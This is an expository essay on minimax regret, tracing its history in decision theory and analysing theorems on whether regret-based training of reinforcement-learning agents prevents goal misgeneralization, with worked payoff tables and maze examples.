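# Is minimax regret a coherent objective for training aligned agents?

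## Regret as a decision rule and as a training objective

Minimax regret is a decision rule suited to cases where the result of a choice depends on unknown facts and the chooser has no trustworthy probabilities for them. The rule measures how far each option could fall short of the best option available, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. Economists have since applied it to medical treatment and climate policy, and since 2020 machine-learning researchers have used it to train artificial agents.

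Using minimax regret to train agents is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to build systems that pursue the goals their designers intended. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that, under stated conditions, the rule keeps an agent from learning the wrong goal. Training for a high average score lacks this guarantee. Decision theorists have objected to minimax regret since the 1950s, however, though they were considering people making choices rather than designers training agents.

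### Three rules and one table

A decision problem has an option set (the options available), a list of states (the ways the unknown facts might turn out) and a payoff for each option in each state. The chooser knows that one of the states holds but not which. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and two states. A yields 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while B yields 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2.

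| Option | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Lowest payoff | Average at even odds | Regret, state 1 | Regret, state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Almost every decision theorist would recommend an option that is at least as good as the other in both states and better in one of them. Here, though, each option has the higher payoff in one state. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019), there is no clearly best way to choose in such cases. Theorists have proposed several rules that reduce a row of payoffs to a single score.

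Maximin scores each option by its lowest payoff and picks the option with the highest score. A's payoff can be as low as 0 and B's is never below 2, so maximin picks B. It would still pick B if the 8 in A's row were 8,000.

The Bayesian rule of expected value needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each state. The rule scores an option by its average payoff under those probabilities. At even odds, A averages 4 and B averages 3, so the rule picks A. If state 1 has probability p, A averages 8p and B averages 4 − 2p, so the rule picks A whenever p is above 0.4.

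The regret of an option in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across states is smallest. Suppose option A yields 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while option B yields 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. A's regret is then 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and B's is 6 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The largest regret is 4 for A and 6 for B, so minimax regret selects A.

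In symbols, write w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in state s, and π(s) for the probability of state s. The three rules are then:

- Maximin: choose c to maximize the minimum over s of w(c, s).
- Expected value: choose c to maximize the sum over s of π(s) · w(c, s).
- Minimax regret: choose c to minimize the maximum over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)], where d runs over the whole option set.

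The score of c depends on the other options only in the last formula, which includes an inner maximum over the option set. Several of the classic objections are based on that maximum.

Maximin and minimax regret are easy to confuse. Manski notes that they are equivalent when the best achievable payoff is the same in every state. Regret is then a constant minus the payoff, so the option with the smallest worst-case regret also has the highest worst-case payoff. The two rules can differ when the best achievable payoff is higher in some states than in others, as it is in state 1 here.

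### Letting a coin decide

The chooser can also randomize between A and B. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) describes flipping a coin to choose between two detective stories in a rental library when he could not decide. Following the statistician Abraham Wald, he counted such "mixed acts" as options in their own right.

Suppose the chooser takes A with probability q. In state 1, B is the mistake. It has a regret of 6 and is chosen with probability 1 − q, so the average regret is 6(1 − q). In state 2, A is the mistake, and the average regret is 4q. Raising q lowers the first average and raises the second, so the larger of the two is minimized where they are equal, at q = 0.6. The worst average regret is then 2.4, well below the 4 from always choosing A. Clinical statisticians use the same product. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical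 Decisions* (2026), the regret of a treatment rule is the probability that it picks the inferior treatment times the welfare lost when it does.

The regret of 2.4 is an average over the coin's outcomes. After the flip, the chooser has either A or B and may still have a regret of 4 or 6.

An expected-value chooser never gains from the coin, because, as Savage points out, a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. A maximin chooser can gain, since taking A with probability 0.2 yields 3.2 on average in either state, while B alone guarantees only 2. That gain depends on there being only two states. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers a planner who knows only a range for the benefit of each of two treatments and may split a population between them. If A's benefit can be anything from 0 to 8 and B's anything from 2 to 4, in any combination,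 then every split does worst when both treatments are at the bottom of their ranges. Maximin therefore gives everyone B, while minimax regret still gives A to 60 percent of the population.

### Savage's repair of maximin

Wald founded statistical decision theory, and his 1950 book on it recommended maximin for choosers who have no prior. He called the rule minimax because he counted losses instead of payoffs. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) recounts that Savage reviewed the book in 1951, found Wald's criterion unduly conservative, and suggested minimax regret instead. In a passage Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage calls maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and objects that following it can mean ignoring evidence altogether.

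His 1954 book illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 in either case. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is not. Someone following maximin throws the ladder away however many tests it passes, because only that choice guarantees a loss of at most 1.

Savage claimed little originality for the repair. Wald had treated problems where the best achievable payoff is zero in every state as typical, and the two rules coincide in those problems. But Wald, in conversation, called the regret version Savage's invention. Savage did not stay with it. He was already a Bayesian of sorts by 1954, and in the preface to the second edition, dated 1971, he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

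Savage also disliked the word "regret" and wrote "loss" instead, because he thought "regret" was too charged with emotion and could suggest that choosers always find out what they missed. Some later work does treat regret as an emotion. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (2021) models a person who anticipates regret and can feel it only on learning that another option would have done better. In his example, the recommended option changes if the person will learn only the outcome and not the state. Savage's reading applies in training, where a program computes the shortfall and nobody has to feel regret.

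### From options to policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can observe. Designers usually want a policy that works in many environments, so they train the agent in many. An agent learning to run mazes may train in thousands, each with its own walls, starting point and target. One fully specified maze is a level, and a policy's return on a level is the total reward it collects there, usually with later rewards discounted.

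Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) observed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that methods for choosing training levels correspond to the old decision rules.

| Decision problem | Training |
|---|---|
| Option | Policy |
| Option set | The policies the agent could end up with |
| State | Level |
| Payoff | Return |
| Prior | Fixed distribution of training levels |

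Expected-value training, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes average return. This is the Bayesian rule with the training distribution as the prior. If an adversary instead picks the levels where the agent's return is lowest, the agent trains by maximin. If the adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, the agent trains by minimax regret.

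Choosing A or B commits the chooser before the state is known, but a policy can respond to what the agent observes. An agent that can tell the two states apart could learn to take A in state 1 and B in state 2, for returns of 8 and 4 and no regret in either. That policy is the only optimum under both minimax regret and expected value (with some probability on each state). Under maximin, any policy that earns 4 in state 2 and at least 4 in state 1 is optimal, because no policy can guarantee more than 4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume for their main results that the agent observes the level. The choice between expected value and minimax regret then matters because real training falls short of the optimum, and the two rules weigh the shortfalls differently. If the agent cannot observe the level, some regret is unavoidable, and in the table the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 2.4.

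### How regret-based training works

Dennis and colleagues introduced regret-based training, technically called regret-based unsupervised environment design. Later versions differ in detail but share a four-step loop.

1. An adversary proposes levels. Dennis and colleagues made the adversary a learning system that builds a maze piece by piece. Other versions draw levels from a generator or make random edits to earlier levels.
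2. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level. This takes some guesswork, since the best possible return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent on the same levels and subtracted the first agent's average return from the second agent's best. A cheaper estimate takes the highest return anyone has yet recorded in that level and subtracts the agent's current average.
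3. The adversary keeps the high-regret levels. In the versions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, it holds a store of fixed size and discards levels with lower regret as it finds ones with higher regret. The original adversary had no store; it received the estimated regret as its own reward, and so learned to build such levels.
4. The agent trains on those levels by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its regret there falls, other levels become the worst ones, and the loop starts again.

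Dennis and colleagues connected this training method to Savage's rule by treating it as a game in which the agent tries to minimize regret while the adversary and the second agent together try to maximize it. They proved that if each side plays its best response to the other, the agent's policy is a minimax regret policy. They acknowledge that learning systems competing in this way need not settle at such a point. Also, in a level where no agent has yet done well, the highest recorded return is below the best possible return, so the agent's regret is underestimated.

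The adversary is rewarded for regret rather than for the agent's failure because an adversary rewarded for failure can wall off the target. No agent can learn anything in an unsolvable maze, and maximin training tends to produce many such mazes. The same problem appears in the table if we add a third state in which A and B both have a payoff of 0. The lowest payoff of each option is then 0, so maximin can't distinguish them, but both have zero regret in the new state, so minimax regret still picks A. In an unsolvable maze, the second agent fails too, so the adversary gets no reward. If solving a maze quickly brings a higher reward, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the second agent solves and the first does not, so the difficulty rises as the first agent improves.

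### The mouse and the corner

Dennis and colleagues wanted agents that stay competent in unfamiliar settings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how a competent agent can still fail in such settings, when it keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The running example in Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a mouse in a maze. The mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in nearly all the training mazes. It could learn to find the cheese or to run to the corner, and the two produce almost the same behavior during training. If it learned to run to the corner, then in deployment mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, it navigates skillfully to an empty corner. This can happen even though the training reward was correct, since it was always given for reaching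 the cheese.

"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal here, meaning an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended one in most training levels. In a distinguishing level, some behavior that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing levels, but a maze is not one if the cheese lies on every shortest route to the corner, because the corner-seeking mouse then picks it up anyway.

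*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, where the agent acts incompetently in new situations. If an agent plans with a model of the world, a better model should reduce incompetence, but an agent with the wrong goal will then pursue that goal more effectively. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. A mouse that could find cheese only in the corner would not meet this condition, because it would lack the skill to find cheese elsewhere.

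Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return, so expected-value training may never correct this behavior. But its maximum regret is close to 1, because it can miss the cheese entirely when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that seeks to maximize regret would therefore keep choosing that maze until the mouse learns to look for cheese. This is the intuition behind the 2025 theorem. It assumes that the adversary can find or build such mazes and that the reward is still correct in them.

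### Two senses of "coherent"

Decision theorists who call a rule incoherent usually mean that its choices in different decision problems are inconsistent with each other. Someone who picks A over B should not switch to B merely because a third option, C, becomes available. Nor should anyone prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret violates the first requirement, and Manski quotes him calling this objection "very serious". The rule is not arbitrary, however. Bonanno notes that John Milnor derived it from a set of axioms the same year, and others have done so since, though these axioms differ from those that lead to expected value.

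For someone training an agent, "coherent" also raises the question of whether training on the objective selects policies that pursue the intended goal. Even if the designer's rule is consistent, the trained mouse may not pursue that goal in mazes it has never seen.

Decision theorists most often hold up expected-value maximization as the model of consistency, yet training with it can produce a mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese. That mouse may also be perfectly consistent, and an observer could describe it as maximizing corner visits. Minimax regret may fail the decision theorists' tests and still produce a mouse that goes to the cheese in every maze, and there is nothing incoherent about that mouse. Only the designer's procedure uses regrets; the mouse follows the resulting policy without computing regrets or comparing itself with policies it might have had.

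The designer's rule and the agent's behavior should therefore be judged separately, although the rule can affect the behavior. This effect is clearest when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. In the two-state table, minimax regret would train such an agent to choose A at random 60% of the time, which an expected-value maximizer would never have a positive reason to do.

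## What minimax regret guarantees about learned goals

The claim that minimax regret keeps an agent from learning the wrong goal rests on two theorems by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, one about expected-value training and one about minimax regret. Both proofs are only a few lines long, and their assumptions are the most interesting part.

### A model of the shift to deployment

The model has a finite set of levels and two goals, the intended one and a proxy. Each goal is a reward function that gives every policy a return between 0 and 1 in every level. The designer rewards only the intended goal and does not need to know what the proxy is.

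In the model, a level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than a threshold C. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is a maze where walls cut off the cheese, because every policy earns 0 there. A maze where walls cut off the corner but not the cheese is distinguishing, because no policy can reach the corner and so all policies tie on the proxy goal, including those that avoid the cheese. Some levels fit neither definition. If the cheese is so far away that the best discounted return is 0.05, a mouse that misses it loses 0.05. With C set at 0.1, that loss is too small for the level to be distinguishing, but it also keeps the level from being non-distinguishing,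 so the model leaves the level out of both training and deployment.

A share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, and in deployment this share rises to β. Goal misgeneralization is most dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1, for example, when the cheese is nearly always in the corner during training but could be anywhere in deployment.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the model includes an optimization error, ε. Training may return any policy whose score on the training objective is within ε of the best possible score. Real learning systems favor some of these policies over others, but the model leaves this out and includes only what each objective permits.

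### What expected-value training permits

Theorem 1 applies when α is at most ε. In that case, some policy within ε of the best average training return is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where its intended return is more than β × C below the best possible.

The proof builds this policy by choosing, for each level, a behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal. In every C-distinguishing level, it chooses one that falls more than C short of optimal on the intended goal, which exists by definition. In the non-distinguishing training levels, any behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

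If ε is 0.01, α is 0.001, β is 1 and C is 0.9, the policy gives up at most 0.001 of average return in training, which is a tenth of the permitted error, but more than 0.9 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that the corner-seeking policy would count as a good enough result of training. A cheese-seeking mouse would score slightly higher, and the proof doesn't show that training would fail to produce one. Whether it would is an empirical question, and in grid-world mazes Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that expected-value training did produce corner-seeking mice when levels that distinguish the two goals were rare.

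### What minimax regret rules out

Under Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best. This holds for every α and β.

1. Because the agent sees the level, a single policy can do the best possible thing in each one. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
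2. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is itself at most ε. The policy's average regret is therefore at most ε under any distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution.
3. Average regret is the average of the best returns minus the policy's own average return. Since one policy attains the best return in every level at once, the average of the best returns is also the best average return. The policy's average return is therefore within ε of the best.

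This proof does not depend on the proxy goal, so the result covers every proxy goal, including those the designer has not thought of. A mouse that heads for dead ends or the nearest wall will have high regret in some maze, just as a corner-seeking mouse does. However, the proof requires that the model's set of levels include every level that might occur in deployment, and that the reward be correct in all of them.

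Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels, its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Because a distribution can put all its weight on one level, the policy's regret in each level is at most ε, and no policy can have a worst-case regret below 0. Such a policy therefore meets the minimax regret standard, even if the method that found it never computes regret.

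The converse does not make minimax regret necessary for every deployment. If a designer knows roughly which mazes the mouse will face, the policy only needs to do well in those. It could have high worst-case regret because it fails in other mazes, but those failures do no harm if the mazes never occur.

### The two guarantees in numbers

Theorem 1 applies only up to α = ε, but expected-value training still has the same weakness beyond that point. The average training regret is α times the average regret in distinguishing levels plus (1 − α) times the average regret in the others. Regret is never negative, so if the total is at most ε, the average regret in distinguishing levels can be as high as ε/α, which happens when the policy makes all its errors in those levels.

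With ε at 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| Share of distinguishing levels in training (α) | Highest average regret in those levels, expected-value training | Highest average regret in those levels, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the last row, ε/α is 10. Regret cannot exceed 1 in this model, so expected-value training gives no useful bound there.

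Even the bound of 0.1 in the first row holds in deployment only if deployment has the same mix of distinguishing levels as training. Suppose 10 percent of training mazes are distinguishing, and 1 percent of those have the cheese in the bottom right. The mouse could fail in every bottom-right maze and lose only 0.001 of average return. If deployment consists entirely of bottom-right mazes, the mouse never finds the cheese. The minimax regret bound applies to each maze separately, so a change in the mix cannot weaken it.

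A similar result holds for systems that learn a reward function from data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri et al. (2025) prove that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Likewise, in the maze model, a small enough ε makes ε/α small for a given α, but for any fixed ε above 0, a small enough α makes the bound useless.

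If α is 0, reducing ε doesn't help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation. If training can return any capable agent that is optimal for the intended goal in the training situations, it can return one that pursues the other goal elsewhere. Minimax regret over the same training situations would have the same problem, because both kinds of agent have zero regret in all of them. Theorem 2 avoids this by letting the adversary use any level in the model, including levels that the training distribution never produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who has no access before deployment to levels that distinguish the two goals may need other assumptions.

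### How much depends on approximation

As with options A and B, an agent that sees the level would reach the same optimum under either objective, as long as every level had a positive probability in training. A policy that was suboptimal in some level could improve there without changing its behavior elsewhere, which would raise its average return.

Supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples, offers a parallel. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that when large networks fit their training data perfectly, their loss is near zero even on the worst group of training examples. Training directly on the worst group's loss therefore achieved little by itself, and the networks still did badly on new examples from some groups. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points when the researchers combined worst-group training with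 stronger regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Regret-based training may have the same problem, because Theorem 2 requires low regret in every level, and low regret in the training levels may not ensure low regret in the others.

The theorems use the same ε for both objectives, but an ε of 0.01 is a shortfall in average return for expected-value training and a limit on the shortfall in the worst level for minimax regret. Every policy that meets the minimax regret standard also meets the expected-value standard, whatever the training distribution, but many policies meet only the expected-value standard. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01 in a group of mazes that makes up 0.001 of training, expected-value training would need an average error of 0.00001. The theorems do not establish which standard is easier to reach in a real training run.

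Results on learning from several data sources give some idea of how much data low regret requires. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) considers a learner that must do well on each of k data distributions, choosing from a finite set of candidate rules. If the learner takes the same number of examples from every distribution, it needs about k times as many as it would for one. If it adapts its sampling as it goes, it needs only the number for one distribution plus a number roughly proportional to k. This is encouraging for regret-based training, which also keeps adapting its choice of levels. But if each maze counts as a separate distribution, k is enormous, because the 13-by-13 grids that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used have more than 10^50 possible wall layouts. An agent can have low regret across so many mazes only if what it learns in some of them carries over to the others, and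 Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that it will.

The adversary can also fail to maximize regret. If its levels give an average regret δ below the highest possible for the current policy, and the agent is within ε of its best response to those levels, the deployment guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. Suppose the adversary has found only mazes with the cheese in the corner. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, so training doesn't correct its goal. But its true worst-case regret is close to 1, so δ is also close to 1 and the guarantee is useless. Theorem 2 assumes that the adversary has already found the mazes that expose a wrong goal, and finding them is probably the hardest part of the problem.

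The theorem therefore nearly restates its premise. If regret is low in every level, return is nearly optimal in every level, so the average return over deployment levels is nearly optimal too. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give a version of the bound for individual levels and remark that it "trivially holds". The theorem is still useful because it identifies a quantity, worst-case regret, that is worth reducing even when the proxy goal is unknown. Average training return lacks this property. But worst-case regret is much harder to check than an average. If a designer tests the mouse in 1,000 random mazes, a type that makes up 0.1 percent of mazes will be missing from the sample about 37 percent of the time.

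The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best possible policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that such comparisons cannot separate a merely suboptimal result from a catastrophic one. They propose two other reference points, the value of deploying no agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the first but far better than the second.

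Suppose the best return in a level is 1 and a policy averages 0.99, so its regret is 0.01. If deploying no agent would yield 0, the policy is very beneficial, but if it would yield 0.995, the policy does harm. An average of 0.99 is also consistent with a 1 percent chance of a return of 0, which might represent a disaster. Theorem 2 limits the average loss from pursuing the wrong goal, but whether that limit is low enough depends on what the returns represent.

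### When the agent cannot see the level

The first and third steps of the proof work only if the policy observes the level. Suppose the mouse may open only one of two identical doors. Cheese worth 1 is behind the left door in one level and behind the right door in another, and the two levels look the same. The best policy for each level earns 1. But the mouse must open the left door with the same probability in both levels, so, as with options A and B, it does best to randomize. Its lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, which it gets by opening each door with probability 0.5.

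This is irreducible regret, and it breaks the link between regret and return in the third step. If the two levels are equally common, the best returns on each level average 1, but the best single policy averages only 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore divide a policy's average regret into its shortfall from the best single policy for that distribution of levels and the irreducible regret of the distribution.

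Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to agents that cannot see the level. A policy within ε of minimax regret falls short of the best average return in deployment by at most ε + g, where g is the irreducible regret gap:

g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret over all levels) − (irreducible regret of the deployment distribution)

If the agent sees the level, both terms are 0 and Theorem 3 reduces to Theorem 2. Suppose the designer's set of levels includes both the two-door rooms and ordinary mazes. The mouse can see all of an ordinary maze, and the cheese there is also worth about 1. The two-door rooms keep the lowest achievable worst-case regret at 0.5, even if deployment contains none of them.

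| Deployment levels | Best average return | Irreducible regret | Gap (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door rooms, cheese on the left half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-door rooms, cheese on the left 80 percent of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary mazes only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a mouse that always opened the left door would earn 0.8 on average. The minimax regret mouse flips a coin and earns 0.5 on average, which is 0.3 less, the most the theorem allows.

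In the third row, the loss is possible but not inevitable. One mouse might flip a coin in the rooms and find the cheese in every maze. Another might also flip a coin in the rooms but lose 0.5 in every maze, although it could have solved them all perfectly. Both follow minimax regret policies with a worst-case regret of 0.5, so minimax regret doesn't favor either one.

A regret bound of 0.5 still gives some protection against proxy goals. It excludes a mouse that always runs to an empty corner, because that mouse has a regret of nearly 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. But a mouse that runs to the corner in half of its runs would satisfy the bound. If the cheese were worth only 0.5 in the mazes and still 1 in the rooms, even a mouse that always ran to the corner would satisfy it.

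Beukman and colleagues give an example with this structure. In their T-shaped mazes, the agent cannot see which arm holds the goal, and it receives 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. Guessing earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1. Solving an ordinary maze is worth at most 0.9, which is less than that regret, so a policy that guesses in the T-shaped mazes and fails in every ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret. Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement that then reduces regret in the remaining levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a refinement of this kind could address the gap.

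Good policies can also be harder to compute when the agent cannot see the level. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study memoryless policies that do not observe which of several environments they are in. Finding the one with the lowest worst-case regret is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. For a single environment, by contrast, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. They prove hardness by translating a logic puzzle into a set of environments where a zero-regret policy exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

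Finding the policy with the highest average return is equally hard. If every environment has positive probability, a policy has zero average regret only when it has zero regret in each environment, so the same translation applies. An agent that sees the level avoids the problem, because an algorithm can then solve each level separately.

In the room where the cheese is on the left 80 percent of the time, the best policy depends on how common each hidden possibility is in deployment. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that choosing training levels adaptively shifts these frequencies. The designer could avoid the shift by drawing the hidden facts from their real distribution, for example by merging the two rooms into a single level where chance puts the cheese on the left 80 percent of the time. The best return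 in the merged level is 0.8, and a mouse that opens the left door has no regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret over all levels then falls to 0, and the full guarantee holds again for the ordinary mazes as well. However, the designer must know the 80 percent figure to do this, so the guarantee now depends on having a prior for the facts that the agent cannot observe.

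## Dependence on options that are not chosen

Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because an option that nobody would choose can still change the regrets of the others. He wanted decision rules to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option the chooser does not pick should leave the choice among the others unchanged. In a passage quoted by Manski, Chernoff points out that in some problems minimax regret picks the third of four strategies but switches to the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He felt that an undesirable strategy should not affect the choice in this way.

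In training, most of the policies in the option set are ones that no designer would want to deploy.

### Adding an option that nobody picks

Suppose a third option, C, joins A and B. It loses 100 in state 1 and yields 10 in state 2.

| Option | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Regret, state 1 | Regret, state 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
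| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | −100 | 10 | 108 | 0 | 108 | n/a |

C has by far the largest regret, so the rule does not pick it. But C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 4 to 10, which adds 6 to the regret of both A and B in that state. A's largest regret rises from 4 to 10. B's largest regret stays at 6, because its regret in state 2 rises from 0 to 6 and its regret in state 1 was already 6. The choice therefore moves from A to B.

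Randomizing does not remove this dependence. Without C, the best mixture takes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. With C available, a chooser who takes A with probability q and B otherwise has an average regret of 6(1 − q) in state 1 and 6 + 4q in state 2. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0, so the chooser should always take B. Adding C to the mixture does not lower the maximum regret. Each percentage point moved from B to C lowers regret by 0.06 in state 2 but raises it by 1.02 in state 1, and moving enough weight from B to A to offset that increase would push regret in state 2 above 6.

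Adding C does not change the choice under maximin or under expected value at even odds. The lowest payoffs of A, B and C are 0, 2 and −100, so maximin still picks B, and its best mixture still takes A 20 percent of the time. Their average payoffs are 4, 3 and −45, so expected value still picks A. Both rules score each option from its own payoffs, so C could be chosen itself but cannot change how A and B compare.

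The choice can still depend on unchosen options when the agent has partial knowledge of the probabilities. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) describes a player with four options, which pay 5, 3, 1 and 1 if the opponent moves left, and 0, 0, 3 and 2 if the opponent moves right. The player knows only that the chance of a move to the right is at least 25 percent, and minimizes the largest expected regret. The first three options tie, each with a largest expected regret of 3. If the first option is removed, the third becomes the only best choice, with a largest expected regret of 1.5.

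The axiom has several versions. According to *Decision-Making Under Ignorance*, Chernoff's is somewhat weaker than the one that requires all of a chooser's decisions to follow from a single ranking. Minimax regret violates even Chernoff's version, because it picks B from the three options but A when C is removed.

### How far a rival can move the choice

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that adding a suitable rival can make any option the minimax regret choice, provided that option is the sole best in at least one state. The rival does far better than every existing option in that state and very badly in all the others. Every existing option then has a large regret in that state, and if the rival's lead is big enough, these regrets exceed the existing options' regrets in every other state. The option that was already best in that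 state has the smallest of these large regrets, so minimax regret selects it.

Adding C shifts the choice to B. Adding instead an option that paid 12 in state 1 and −100 in state 2 would shift it to A, whose regret would be 4 in each state, while B's would be 10 in state 1. Even a chooser who could randomize would then always take A. The original 60–40 mixture of A and B can therefore become all A or all B, depending on which option is added.

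Anderson and Zachary show that changing how the regrets are combined, instead of taking the largest, satisfies independence only if the resulting rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. Their result applies when there are at least three options and the rule minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of an option's regrets.

1. A third option can raise the best payoff in a state, which adds the same amount to the regret of every other option there. C added 6 to the regrets of both A and B.
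2. Independence requires the ranking of A and B to survive every such addition. The ranking can therefore depend only on the differences between their regrets. B's regret is 6 higher than A's in state 1 and 4 lower in state 2, whether or not C is available.
3. Given continuity, the rule must multiply the difference in each state by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights cannot be negative, so after scaling they serve as probabilities. Minimizing expected regret is the same as minimizing expected cost, because the average of the best achievable costs is the same for every option.

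A designer therefore can't fix minimax regret by adjusting the formula without also introducing a prior. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median outcome of the available options instead of the best, because a single extreme option affects the median less. This might suit a planner, but in training, a policy that does about as well as the median policy may be far from optimal, so the guarantee about deployment would no longer hold.

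Anderson and Zachary focus mainly on public investment. Planners like minimax regret partly because it gives them a clear procedure that avoids any appearance of favoritism. National Grid, the electricity system operator in Great Britain, has used it to decide each year which network projects to start. But if firms propose the projects, they can influence the benchmark for regret. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can approve any combination of projects X, Y and Z, and the total savings are the sum of the savings from each approved project.

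| Approved projects | Saving, scenario 1 | Saving, scenario 2 | Saving, scenario 3 | Largest regret if Z is not proposed | Largest regret if Z is proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X and Y | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y and Z | −1 | −1 | 4 | n/a | 4 |

The planner approves X and Y if Z is not on the list, but only Y if it is. Z is not built in either case, but Y and Z together would save 4 in scenario 3, which is 3 more than X and Y together. A competitor of the firm behind X could therefore get X rejected by proposing Z, without expecting to build it.

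### What the other rules give up

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares the classical decision rules by which axioms they satisfy. None of the rules satisfies every axiom that seems reasonable, so minimax regret's violation of one does not settle which rule to use.

Maximin satisfies independence but violates an axiom that the lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (Delft University of Technology, 2010) call bonus invariance. If every option's payoff in some state rises by the same amount, the choice should stay the same, because the bonus arrives whatever the chooser does. Suppose state 2 brings a bonus of 10, so that A pays 8 or 10 and B pays 2 or 14. Maximin switches from B to A, whose lowest payoff is now 8. Minimax regret makes the same choice as before, because the bonus also raises the best payoff in state 2 by 10, which leaves each option's regret unchanged.

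Expected value with a fixed prior satisfies both axioms, but it requires a prior. Assigning equal probability to every listed state supplies one, but the choice then depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Suppose someone splits state 2 into two states with identical payoffs. A now averages 8/3 and B averages 10/3, so the choice switches from A to B, although the options have not changed. Duplicating a state does not change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

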